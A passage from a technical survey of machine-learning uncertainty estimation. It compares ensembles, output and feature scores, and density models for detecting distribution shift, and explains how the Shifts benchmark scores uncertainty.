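Aldomà and colleagues trained an ensemble of five small networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They tested it on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% pictures of house numbers from SVHN. House numbers were more common among the images with high total entropy, but many CIFAR-10 photographs had equally high entropy. Knowledge uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 photographs. When the researchers increased the share of house numbers, the mean knowledge uncertainty at a given level of data uncertainty fell. Detection was even worse when they replaced the house numbers with noisy versions of CIFAR-10 photographs.

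They also discarded the most uncertain images step by step and measured the accuracy on the rest. Knowledge uncertainty gave the worst ranking, behind data uncertainty and the highest averaged probability. But this procedure tests error detection as well as shift detection. The individual networks were about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10. So for a typical member, about 26 of every 100 test images were ordinary photographs it misclassified, and 20 were house numbers.

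The networks' weakness may also have affected the comparison of knowledge uncertainty between the two datasets, since poorly trained members can disagree about ordinary photographs too. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) used the same pair of datasets with ResNet18, a deeper standard network. The ensemble's mutual information reached a ROC-AUC of 87.2%. A measure that is zero whenever the members favour the same class reached only 77.6%, so differences in the members' confidence carried useful information. Mutual information can therefore detect house numbers fairly well, but the paper's main comparison covers only measures of knowledge uncertainty, so it does not show that mutual information works better than data uncertainty.

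### Bias that looks like noise

Shared errors also distort the split between data and knowledge uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, explain this with regression ensembles whose members each predict a mean μ and a variance. For a fixed μ, the variance that minimises the training loss is the average squared miss. If the true mean is f and the true noise variance is s², that average is

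(f − μ)² + s²

The learned variance includes the model's systematic error as well as the noise. Suppose the true mean is 10 degrees, the noise variance is 1, and every member predicts 13. Each member learns a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The ensemble's data uncertainty is 10 and its knowledge uncertainty is zero, although a better model could remove nine-tenths of the total.

They also argue that each method captures only part of the variance. Two networks can differ because they started from different random weights or learned from different samples of data. A deep ensemble measures only the first effect, since all its members train on the same examples.

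They test both arguments on noisy points from the curve

sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³))

where the noise has variance x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve completes more than seven oscillations with almost no noise. Beyond that, it is smooth but noisy. A deep ensemble failed to follow the oscillations, and there it gave high data uncertainty and low knowledge uncertainty, which is the wrong way round. For comparison, a flat line through the oscillations would have an average squared miss of about 0.5, while the true noise variance is below 0.03.

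To measure the missing variance, the researchers drew 20 separate datasets from the same process and trained ten networks on each. With 100 training points per dataset, the average variance of the 200 networks' predictions was 0.041. A deep ensemble of ten networks trained on a single dataset gave only 0.007, and bagging gave 0.006. With 500 points, the average variance was 0.013 for the 200 networks and 0.004 for the deep ensemble.

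Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of knowledge uncertainty as lower bounds. This seems right for deep ensembles, but it isn't safe for every method. At 100 points, two of the Bayesian methods they tested gave variances about 50 and 100 times the reference value.

Underestimating knowledge uncertainty by the same factor everywhere would not harm shift detection. But in the sine example, knowledge uncertainty stayed low in a region where the predictions were badly wrong. The test points came from the same distribution as the training points, so the example shows a failure to detect errors and does not directly show how knowledge uncertainty would rank shifted inputs.

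### Data and knowledge uncertainty rise together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that an image rarely has a high value of one component and a low value of the other, as it easily could if the two measured different things. They computed both components for twelve methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. For every method, the rank correlation between the components was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

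Some correlation is unavoidable. ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so models also learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this scarcity accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas that split the uncertainty.

A calculation with two classes shows how the formulas can produce it. A classifier first computes a raw score z and then converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let two members' raw scores differ by 1 on each of two inputs:

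| Raw scores | Probabilities of the first class | Data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.663 | 0.030 |
| 4.5 and 3.5 | 0.989 and 0.971 | 0.096 | 0.002 |

The members' raw scores are equally far apart in both rows, but mutual information is about 14 times higher in the first because converting scores to probabilities shrinks the differences between confident predictions. A familiar but ambiguous input can therefore have higher mutual information than a shifted input on which the members' raw scores differ more.

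Label noise doesn't seem to explain why images with higher data uncertainty also tend to have higher knowledge uncertainty. Aldomà and colleagues swapped the labels of up to half the cats and dogs in their training data. Average data uncertainty rose and average knowledge uncertainty stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts, but the relation between the two across images hardly changed.

Other uncertainty scores often detected shift better than ensemble disagreement did. Mucsányi and colleagues tested detection on ImageNet pictures with mild corruptions, such as noise and blur, that reduced accuracy by 27%. Their best ensemble-like method lost its entire advantage over a single ordinary network when they replaced its best-performing score with mutual information, which measures disagreement. Aldomà and colleagues point out that, in the detailed results, measures of data uncertainty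 detected the corrupted images better than measures of knowledge uncertainty. They cite two studies from 2025 with the same finding.

The facial-expression study by Inoshita and Ueno is slightly more favourable to knowledge uncertainty. They fine-tuned five copies of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, on faces that were each labelled by ten people. Knowledge uncertainty was better than data uncertainty at detecting corrupted images, with a ROC-AUC of 59.9% against 58.7%, but worse at identifying the faces on which people disagreed, with 86.1% against 89.7%. Knowledge uncertainty also did worse than the confidence of a single network when the corruption covered the centre of the face.

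They argue that the split is still valuable because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. A system should report an ambiguous expression as ambiguous but refuse to classify a corrupted picture. Knowledge uncertainty kept 18.0% of the ambiguous familiar faces at a threshold that rejected 70% of corrupted pictures, compared with 9.8% for a single network's top probability. Despite this improvement, the threshold on knowledge uncertainty still rejected 82% of the ambiguous faces, a larger share than of the corrupted pictures it was meant to catch.

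The score also barely distinguished a second collection of faces from the usual test pictures, with a ROC-AUC of only 53.8%. Inoshita and Ueno regard this as desirable selectivity, because the second collection is statistically close to the first. However, accuracy fell from 86% on the usual pictures to about 71% on the second collection, and a user would probably want a warning about a drop that large.

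### Object detectors on drawings and tattoos

Total uncertainty can also respond weakly to a severe shift. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested three object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. The detectors were trained on ordinary photographs and tested on six kinds of shifted picture, including paintings, sketches and tattoos. The table shows the results with Monte Carlo dropout. Accuracy is mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1.

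| Detector | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, tattoos | Entropy, photographs | Entropy, tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | 0.0092 | 0.0112 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | 0.0936 | 0.1247 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | 0.796 | 1.569 |

All three detectors lost more than two-thirds of their accuracy. Entropy nearly doubled for Faster R-CNN but rose by only 22% for YOLOv8x and 33% for RT-DETRx. YOLOv8x was about half as accurate on sketches as on paintings (0.201 versus 0.382), yet its entropy was almost the same (0.01030 versus 0.01026). Shifts of very different severity thus produced nearly equal scores, even though the scores were far below their mathematical maximum.

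Two features of the measurement may contribute. For YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, the entropy is an average over separate yes-or-no probabilities for every class, and most classes are clearly absent from any given box. The researchers also computed entropy only for boxes that passed a confidence threshold, so objects the detector missed did not affect the score. The results are also averages, and even a small rise can still be easy to detect if the scores vary little from picture to picture.

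### Why the weather ensemble did better

On the weather data from *Shifts*, by contrast, the knowledge uncertainty of a boosted-tree ensemble was clearly the best sign of shift. Trees alone don't seem to explain this, since *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* found knowledge uncertainty less dependable for trees than for neural networks.

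Noise in the familiar data is a more plausible explanation. Weather is hard to predict even in known climates, so total uncertainty is high on many ordinary records as well as on shifted ones. Ensemble members that have learned from three million records can agree that a familiar situation is ambiguous, so their disagreement stands out when the situation is new. But most CIFAR-10 photographs have an obvious label. When the small networks in Aldomà and colleagues' test were uncertain about a photograph, the cause was probably poor training, which also makes members disagree. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two experiments also differ in model type and kind of shift.

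Temperature forecasting models also don't compress raw scores into probabilities, since they output the mean and the variance separately. Results from another regression study, *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026), are consistent with this explanation. The study uses an ensemble to correct gyroscope readings. As the researchers applied stronger disturbances, the variance of the members' predictions rose, and its values under normal and disturbed conditions overlapped very little. Estimates of data uncertainty also rose, but their values overlapped much more.

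Li and colleagues argue that knowledge uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting shift as familiar data accumulate, because the posterior narrows towards a single model. If so, disagreement might be less useful on a dataset as large as the weather dataset. But their argument assumes that enough familiar data will determine the model's behaviour on all inputs, and in Young's example of the hidden bit, no amount of familiar data does.

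### Defences of ensembles

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles under shift comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), in which Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several methods on shifted data. According to Aldomà and colleagues, a deep ensemble of only five members did best, but every method, including the ensemble, gave poor results as a score for shift.

Later comparisons also suggest that alternatives to ensembles can be worse. Evidential models are single networks trained to output a distribution over possible predictions, so they should need less compute than an ensemble. In the ImageNet tests in *probly*, they were among the worst methods at detecting shift.

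Hofman and colleagues defend using different scores for different tasks. They prove that a system that withholds its least certain predictions should rank them by total uncertainty, provided the ensemble's beliefs are accurate and the uncertainty measure matches the loss the user cares about. Knowledge uncertainty should therefore perform worse than total uncertainty on this task, but that is not evidence against using it to detect shift. For shift detection, they found mutual information the best of three measures of knowledge uncertainty, but they warn that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift.

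An ensemble that detects shift poorly may still be good at telling its wrong predictions from its right ones. When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet pictures until accuracy fell below 25%, the ROC-AUC for this task stayed nearly constant for almost every method. On CIFAR-10, it fell along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the wider range of pictures in ImageNet may explain the difference.

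### Proposed remedies

One approach is to estimate the two components separately instead of splitting one prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a score based on distance from the training data, and the rank correlation fell to 0.15. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 across 21,324 object detections, using separate estimates from a network's internal features. The two scores therefore need not be highly correlated, but a low correlation alone doesn't show that either is correct, because random scores would also be uncorrelated.

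Other methods keep the ensemble or the Bayesian network but change how it is fitted. *JUCAL* (2026) calibrates an ensemble's data and knowledge uncertainty separately, instead of adjusting only the total. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, train three networks in sequence for regression. The first learns the mean, and the second learns the noise from the first network's squared residuals. The third, a Bayesian network, uses this noise estimate to update the mean and estimate knowledge uncertainty. Their derivation assumes that the error in the mean disappears as the data grow. If it doesn't, the squared residuals contain bias, and the objection by Jiménez and colleagues still applies.

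Aldomà and colleagues propose a more fundamental change, which is to model how plausible the input is, p(x), as well as the outcome given the input, p(y|x). An image of an airplane could then receive a low joint probability, p(x) p(y|x), even if every ensemble member confidently classified it as a dog. When they weighted the ensemble's predictions by the true input density, the ranking of images in their CIFAR-10 and SVHN mixture improved substantially. This is a best case because the true density is not available in practice.

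Learning p(x) for images is very difficult, and density models sometimes assign higher probability to shifted images than to familiar ones. A low joint probability also doesn't show whether the input was strange or the label was uncertain, so one proposal is to check p(x) first and run the classifier only on plausible inputs. Even a perfect model of p(x) would miss a pure concept shift.

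## Scores from a single network's outputs, features or a density model

Many scores use a single trained network without modifying it, which takes less computation than an ensemble. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes such scores as often the most practical and least computationally demanding way to detect shift, now that models and their training sets are so large.

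A classifier works in two stages, and a score for detecting shift can come from either. Most of the network turns an input into a long list of numbers, its *features*. The last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, the *logit*.

### Scores from the outputs

Let z_k be the logit for class k. The softmax gives that class the probability

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Three common scores, with signs chosen so that a higher value is more suspicious, are

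Softmax score = −max_k p(k)

Maximum-logit score = −max_k z_k

Energy = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

The softmax score is the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in 2016. Four sets of logits show how the scores differ:

| Logits | Softmax score | Maximum-logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 1) | −0.997 | −8 | −8.003 |
| (4, −2, −3) | −0.997 | −4 | −4.003 |
| (6, 0, 0) | −0.995 | −6 | −6.005 |
| (5, 5, 5) | −0.333 | −5 | −6.099 |

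Subtracting 4 from every logit in the first row gives the second row. The probabilities stay the same, so the softmax score is identical for the two inputs, while the other scores rate the second as more suspicious. Energy is based on the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it rates (5, 5, 5) as slightly less suspicious than (6, 0, 0), even though (5, 5, 5) gives all three classes equal probability.

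Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the training loss unchanged, so ordinary training does not fix their overall level. Scores that use the maximum logit or energy therefore rely on an empirical tendency for familiar inputs to get larger logits, which often holds. According to *Catalyst* (2026), most later output scores are based on energy because it performed better than the softmax score.

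But the order can reverse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) compares the scores on a network that learns 200 bird species in stages. With five stages, ROC-AUC was 79.3% for the softmax score, 84.2% for the maximum logit and 83.8% for energy. With 20 stages, it was 79.6% for the softmax score, 78.1% for the maximum logit and 73.4% for energy.

The length of training also matters. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. Its confidence matched its accuracy best after 60 passes. After that, accuracy improved only slightly, but the network became almost as confident on the images it had been uncertain about as on the rest. This squeezed together the values that must stay apart for a softmax score to detect shift, whereas a rise in confidence that kept the images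 in the same order would not affect detection.

### Distance from the training features

Feature scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The best known uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts a gap as larger in directions where the training features vary less. Let e(x) be the features of input x, μ_c the average features of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

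s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

For example, suppose there are two independent features with variances 4 and 0.25, and two classes centred at (0, 0) and (10, 0). An input at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25 to the first class and 49/4 = 12.25 to the second, so its score is 2.25. An input at (0, 1.5) has squared distances of 2.25/0.25 = 9 and 100/4 + 9 = 34, so its score is 9. The second input is half as far from the first class in ordinary distance, but its score is higher because it differs from the class centre in a direction in which familiar inputs hardly vary.

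An alternative, the k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN), is the distance to the k-th closest training example. It needs no class averages or covariance matrix.

These scores are estimated from a finite set of reference examples, so a different set would give somewhat different values. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, derive the size of this variation for the ordinary distance to a class average. If the class has n reference examples and its features have standard deviation σ in the direction of the input, the score's standard error is about σ/√n. In a collection of skin-lesion images, n ranged from 80 for the rarest class to 4,693 for the most common. If σ is equal for both, the score for the rarest class has almost eight times the standard error.

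Lee and Kang also found that nine of eleven standard scores tended to be highest where the verdict was most stable. Very unfamiliar inputs usually lie in directions of low variance, where σ is small. Setting aside the highest-scoring inputs as too uncertain to judge would therefore remove the wrong ones, and Lee and Kang found this worse than choosing at random. The scores may still be good at detecting shift, since a stable verdict can be wrong.

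### Evidential models and reconstruction error

An *evidential* model outputs K positive numbers α_k, with total α_0, that define a distribution over the probabilities of K classes. Its predicted probability for class k is α_k/α_0, and α_0 acts as an amount of evidence. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) measures data uncertainty as 1 − max_k α_k/α_0 and knowledge uncertainty as K/α_0. The outputs (20, 20, 20) and (2, 2, 2) both give each class a probability of one third, so both have a data uncertainty of 0.667, but the first has a knowledge uncertainty of 0.05 and the second has 0.5.

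Training labels don't specify how large the total should be, so its size depends on the loss. Ni and colleagues found that with the original evidential loss, knowledge uncertainty sometimes rose when they added training data, although it should have fallen. They derived a new loss from possibility theory, in which the most plausible hypothesis has the value 1 and the values need not sum to 1. With this loss, knowledge uncertainty fell steadily as they added data.

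They also tested detection of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and averaged the results over 19 kinds of corruption. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores 50 on this measure if familiar and corrupted images are equally common.

| Corruption severity | Ordinary network | Original evidential loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 56.4 | 54.8 | 58.8 |
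| 2 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 65.2 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 62.5 | 69.8 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| 5 (strongest) | 75.0 | 70.2 | 79.7 |

The original evidential model did worse than an ordinary network at every level. The new loss helped, but mild corruption remained hard to detect. All these figures use data uncertainty, which for the ordinary network is equivalent to the softmax score. They therefore don't show whether K/α_0, the quantity that motivates evidential models, can detect corruption.

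*Reconstruction error* takes a different approach. A second network, the decoder G, learns to rebuild the input from its features, and the score is the total absolute difference between the input and the rebuilt version:

s(x) = ‖G(e(x)) − x‖₁

The decoder is trained only on familiar inputs, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. But the features leave out details that don't matter for the classifier's task, and the decoder can't restore these even for a training image. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (Xu, Wang and Fan, 2026) shows this problem in a network that detects glaucoma in photographs of the retina. The reconstruction error was often largest around blood vessels, while the signs of glaucoma are in the optic disc and cup. The paper's method, DRUE, compares two reconstructions, one from the last block of the network and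 one from the block before, so that details missing from both cancel out.

They trained on one collection of retina photographs and tested detection on two others, PAPILA and ACRIMA, and on two collections with no retinas. The table shows ROC-AUC.

| Score | PAPILA | ACRIMA | Skin lesions | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUE | 87% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64% | 85% | 90% | 94% |
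| Entropy of one network | 38% | 49% | 80% | 88% |

Entropy did worse than chance on PAPILA, so the network's predictions were usually more confident on the shifted retinal images than on the familiar ones. Reconstruction did far better, but the second decoder added little. A single decoder working from the final features already reached 86% on PAPILA, and the one-point difference between one decoder and two is well within the variation between runs.

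### The case against scores from a classifier

Li and colleagues argue that refining such scores cannot solve the basic problem. They object that output scores measure only how clearly a known label fits, and that feature scores measure only whether the input has unusual values on the features the network learned. Neither kind shows whether the input came from the training distribution. Training does not push a classifier to learn this, because it rewards only features that separate the known classes.

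Their simplest experiment used a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate on those classes. They then showed it pictures of dogs, whose features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached a ROC-AUC of only 53.7%. The network had learned features for telling cats from vehicles, and those features applied to dogs just as well.

To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from shifted features using labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. They tested it on four networks trained on ImageNet and three shifted collections, which were the species photographs of iNaturalist, close-ups of textures, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Even the oracle made many errors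 on the harder collections. Li and colleagues treat its shortfall from 100% as irreducible for any feature score. This is a good approximation but not strictly a bound, because a curved boundary could separate features that a flat one can't, and the oracle used only the features just before the last layer.

The Mahalanobis score fell well below the oracle, largely because it gave weight to irrelevant directions in feature space. Suppose, for example, that the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the shift moves a single feature by three standard deviations. The squared distance on that feature alone gives a ROC-AUC of 97%. With 512 features, the squared distance of a familiar input averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and the shift adds only 9 to the average, so ROC-AUC falls to about 58%.

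Li and colleagues measured this loss by finding the main directions of variation in the familiar and shifted features together, then keeping the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best detection. The Mahalanobis score gained more than ten points on average. For the two vision transformers, the gain closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

But choosing which directions to keep requires examples of the shift, and the choice doesn't carry over to other shifts. The 32 directions that helped one transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it much worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist species.

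Output scores have the same problem with overlapping features, since the logits depend only on the features. They also do poorly at separating inputs with ambiguous labels from unfamiliar inputs. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so they could have several labels. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, output scores separated the two with a ROC-AUC of about 60%.

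A network can also make the opposite mistake and predict confidently on a shifted input. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it labelled real trucks. On the striped pictures in the texture collection, every output score detected the shift only about as well as guessing.

They also set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of shifted images that were accepted too. Across 14 networks and the three shifted collections, the softmax score missed 66.5% of shifted images on average, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy each missed more than 60%. A language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another missed at least 95% of examples taken from image captions, and 83% to 88% of those adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

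### Their tests of the usual remedies

Adding output and feature scores should help if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues found that it helped on textures with some networks, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. *CORE* (2026) combines them more selectively, adding the network's confidence to a score from the part of the features that doesn't affect the logits. This might recover information that the last layer ignores, but not information that the network never learned.

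They tested knowledge uncertainty with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, trained to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added familiar data, the plausible weights for the layer converged, and detection worsened until it was close to that of a single ordinary model. This fits their argument about accumulating data but is weak evidence about deep ensembles, because the members of an ensemble also differ in their features.

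*Outlier exposure* trains the network to give every class equal probability on extra images from outside its classes. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. Having learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images, the network also became over 10% less accurate on altered or differently sourced pictures of the classes it knew.

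One can also add an "anything else" class to the network. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither known class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

The errors fell slowly as models got larger. With the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle was still more than five points short of a perfect ROC-AUC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score was well below the oracle's. Some networks improved suddenly, but they had been pretrained on the larger image collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so the objects meant to be unfamiliar were already familiar to them.

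### Density models and the likelihood failure

A *density model* estimates p(x) without using labels. Flagging inputs with low p(x) can miss shifted data, even though the method seems suited to the task. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs. Li and colleagues cite several groups that found such reversals.

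Even an exactly correct density model can assign higher likelihood to shifted inputs than to familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs follow the normal distribution N(0, 1) and shifted inputs follow N(0, 0.01). The shifted inputs cluster near zero, where the familiar density is highest, so using low density to detect them gives a ROC-AUC of only 6%. With 3,072 independent values per input, as many as in a small colour photograph, the average log-likelihood is about 1,500 higher for shifted inputs than for familiar ones. Images with little variation can similarly get a high likelihood from a model trained only on busier ones.

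Density models of images introduce further errors. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that *normalizing flows*, density models built from reversible transformations, mainly capture correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of what a picture shows. They trained flows of different sizes on photographs of faces and found that, beyond some point, flows that fit the faces better were worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

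They give a more fundamental objection too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is shifted are proportional to

p(x | shifted) / p(x)

A density model estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between shifted and familiar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and shifted ones follow N(2, 1). The ratio rises with x, so the best detector flags large values of x and has a ROC-AUC of 92%. The correct density model also flags large negative values, which are almost certainly familiar, so its ROC-AUC is only 86%. A model whose mean is wrongly placed far to the left detects the shift as well as possible, because its density falls as x increases.

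The same conflict appeared with real features. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a density model with one normal distribution per class, all with the same covariance matrix. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the matrix estimated from ImageNet features with one that treats all directions alike. As they did, the model fitted the familiar data less and less well but kept getting better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

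One fix is to test whether an input is *typical* instead of whether its density is high. A point drawn from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions nearly always has a length close to √d. The origin has the highest density but a length of zero, so a test based on length correctly classifies it as atypical. But the average of the d coordinates is usually close to zero, so a test based on that average would classify the origin as typical. The result depends on the property tested, and the training data alone don't determine which property to choose.

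Other fixes from 2019 compare the likelihood with a second quantity. Ren and colleagues divided it by the likelihood under another model, while Serrà and colleagues corrected it for the complexity of the image. Both bring the score closer to the ratio above, but the second quantity is only a substitute for p(x | shifted), which is unknown before the shift occurs. These corrections should work well when the real shift resembles the assumed one.

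Newer generative models still have this difficulty. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, using its denoising error as the score. Trained on ImageNet, the model detected iNaturalist pictures fairly well but failed completely on textures, because it could often restore noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on any. Reconstruction error has the same weakness whenever an unfamiliar input is easy to reconstruct.

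The level of detail in p(x) also matters. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of individual breeds makes a typical dog look 100 times less likely than a typical cat. Both should count as ordinary if the user wants to detect other animals, and only the user's purpose determines which level of detail is right.

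### The practical case for these scores

The strongest recent evidence that the scores are useful comes from *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which doesn't discuss the argument by Li and colleagues. Krumpl and colleagues value scores that work on an existing network, preserve its accuracy and need no examples of the shift in advance. They tested 21 such scores on 56 networks that had the same architecture and were all trained on ImageNet, but by different methods. The eight shifted datasets ranged from objects similar to the ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

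The table shows ROC-AUC for three of the scores. GRAM compares statistics of the features at many layers with their usual values.

| Score | Wrong against right predictions | Shifted against correctly classified images | Shifted against misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The softmax score was the best of the three at detecting errors, but it often flagged familiar images as shifted when the network had misclassified them. GRAM detected shift well but was no better than guessing at detecting errors. These results support Li and colleagues' criticism of output scores, but they also show that a score from inside a classifier can distinguish an unfamiliar input from an uncertain label. GRAM also uses earlier layers, which may retain details missing from the features the oracle used.

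A ROC-AUC near 90% is useful for ranking images for inspection, but the average includes some very easy shifts, and no score was best in every case. The kind of shift accounted for 34% of the variation in ROC-AUC, and the match between score and training method for another 21%. Several scores did best, or nearly so, on the standard network that researchers usually use to develop them. More accurate networks tended to detect shift better up to that network's accuracy of 76%, but above it the trend was slightly negative. For networks trained by newer methods, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics.

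Results on other benchmarks also weaken the case for using these scores in practice. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that they often stop improving when new classes resemble the known ones. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports that the performance of many of them varies widely on medical and industrial images.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the shifts tested. Krumpl and colleagues test only images of new classes and average their results over easy and hard collections. Li and colleagues also test detection mainly on new classes, but they look for cases in which the new class shares the learned features or gets a confident label. Their examples show that a detector with a high average score can still fail on a particular shift. Krumpl and colleagues' averages suggest that such failures need not be typical for a network that has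 learned features for 1,000 classes.

Neither comparison provides much evidence about shifts in which the labels stay the same, such as a new hospital or a noisier camera. The corrupted photographs and the retina images are shifts of this kind. On the mildest corruptions and both retina collections, scores from an ordinary network's outputs were either little better than guessing or worse than guessing. Li and colleagues see a conflict of aims, because engineers design and train networks so that noise or a change of camera will not alter the prediction. If they succeeded completely, the outputs would contain no sign of the shift, but the shift would also not reduce accuracy.

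## How the Shifts benchmark and its 2021 competition scored uncertainty

The Shifts benchmark, which Yandex built with the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, evaluates a model's accuracy on shifted data together with its uncertainty scores, whereas most of the comparisons so far evaluate them separately. Malinin and colleagues give the two equal importance because nobody can collect enough data to cover every condition a deployed model will meet. They want a model to stay accurate where possible and to give high uncertainty elsewhere.

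The organisers expect errors to become more likely and larger as the shift increases, and they want uncertainty to rise with them. Individual inputs can depart from this pattern. For example, dense Moscow traffic can be hard even though it is familiar, and a new street in Tel Aviv can be easy. They therefore evaluate each model on a mixture of in-domain and shifted data, and compare the uncertainty of each prediction with its error rather than with the input's origin.

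### The data splits and the competition

Each of the three tracks has a training set, a development set for building and tuning models, and an evaluation set for the final comparison. The development and evaluation sets each contain an in-domain part and a shifted part.

| Track | Training data | Shifted development data | Shifted evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Tropical, dry and mild climates, September to early April | Snowy climates, July and August | Snowy and polar climates, mid-May to early July |
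| Translation | Mostly news and parliamentary text | Reddit comments from an earlier challenge | Newly collected Reddit comments |
| Vehicle motion | Moscow in dry weather | Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor |

The shift in the evaluation set differs from the shift in the development set, so that a model tuned to one unfamiliar condition is still tested on another. This works best for vehicle motion, where the two shifted sets come from different cities. In translation, both shifted sets come from Reddit, so the evaluation set mainly tests new examples of the same kind of shift.

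The development data came with annotations such as climate or city. Malinin and colleagues intended these for analysing results, not for building models, because a developer usually doesn't know in advance how the data will shift. They consider this setting harder than that of WILDS, another collection of shifted datasets, where such information is available.

The competition was part of NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. According to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, in the first phase, from 20 July to 17 October, participants built models and compared them on a development leaderboard. The organisers then released the evaluation inputs without the true outcomes or the annotations. Participants had until 7 November to adjust their models and submit a prediction and an uncertainty score for every input, a week longer than scheduled in the launch announcement, Yandex Research's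 *Shifts Challenge at NeurIPS 2021*. The organisers checked the submissions and announced the results on 30 November.

Each track offered prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000. Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge* reports 50 participants from 13 countries in the development phase, and 17 teams and individuals in the evaluation phase, which is a small field for three tracks. The translation track had no winner because no entry beat the organisers' benchmark.

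### The error-retention curve

The competition's main measure imagines a model that can hand its most uncertain cases to a person who always knows the right answer. To draw the curve, sort the N predictions from the most certain to the most uncertain, and call their errors e_1, e_2 and so on up to e_N. If the model keeps the first k predictions and the truth replaces the rest, the average error is

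E(k/N) = (1/N) Σ_{i≤k} e_i

The replaced predictions have zero error but still count in the average, so the sum is divided by N, not k. The *error-retention curve* plots this average against the share of predictions kept, k/N. It starts at zero, where true values have replaced all the predictions, and ends at the model's ordinary average error. R-AUC is the area under this curve, and lower is better.

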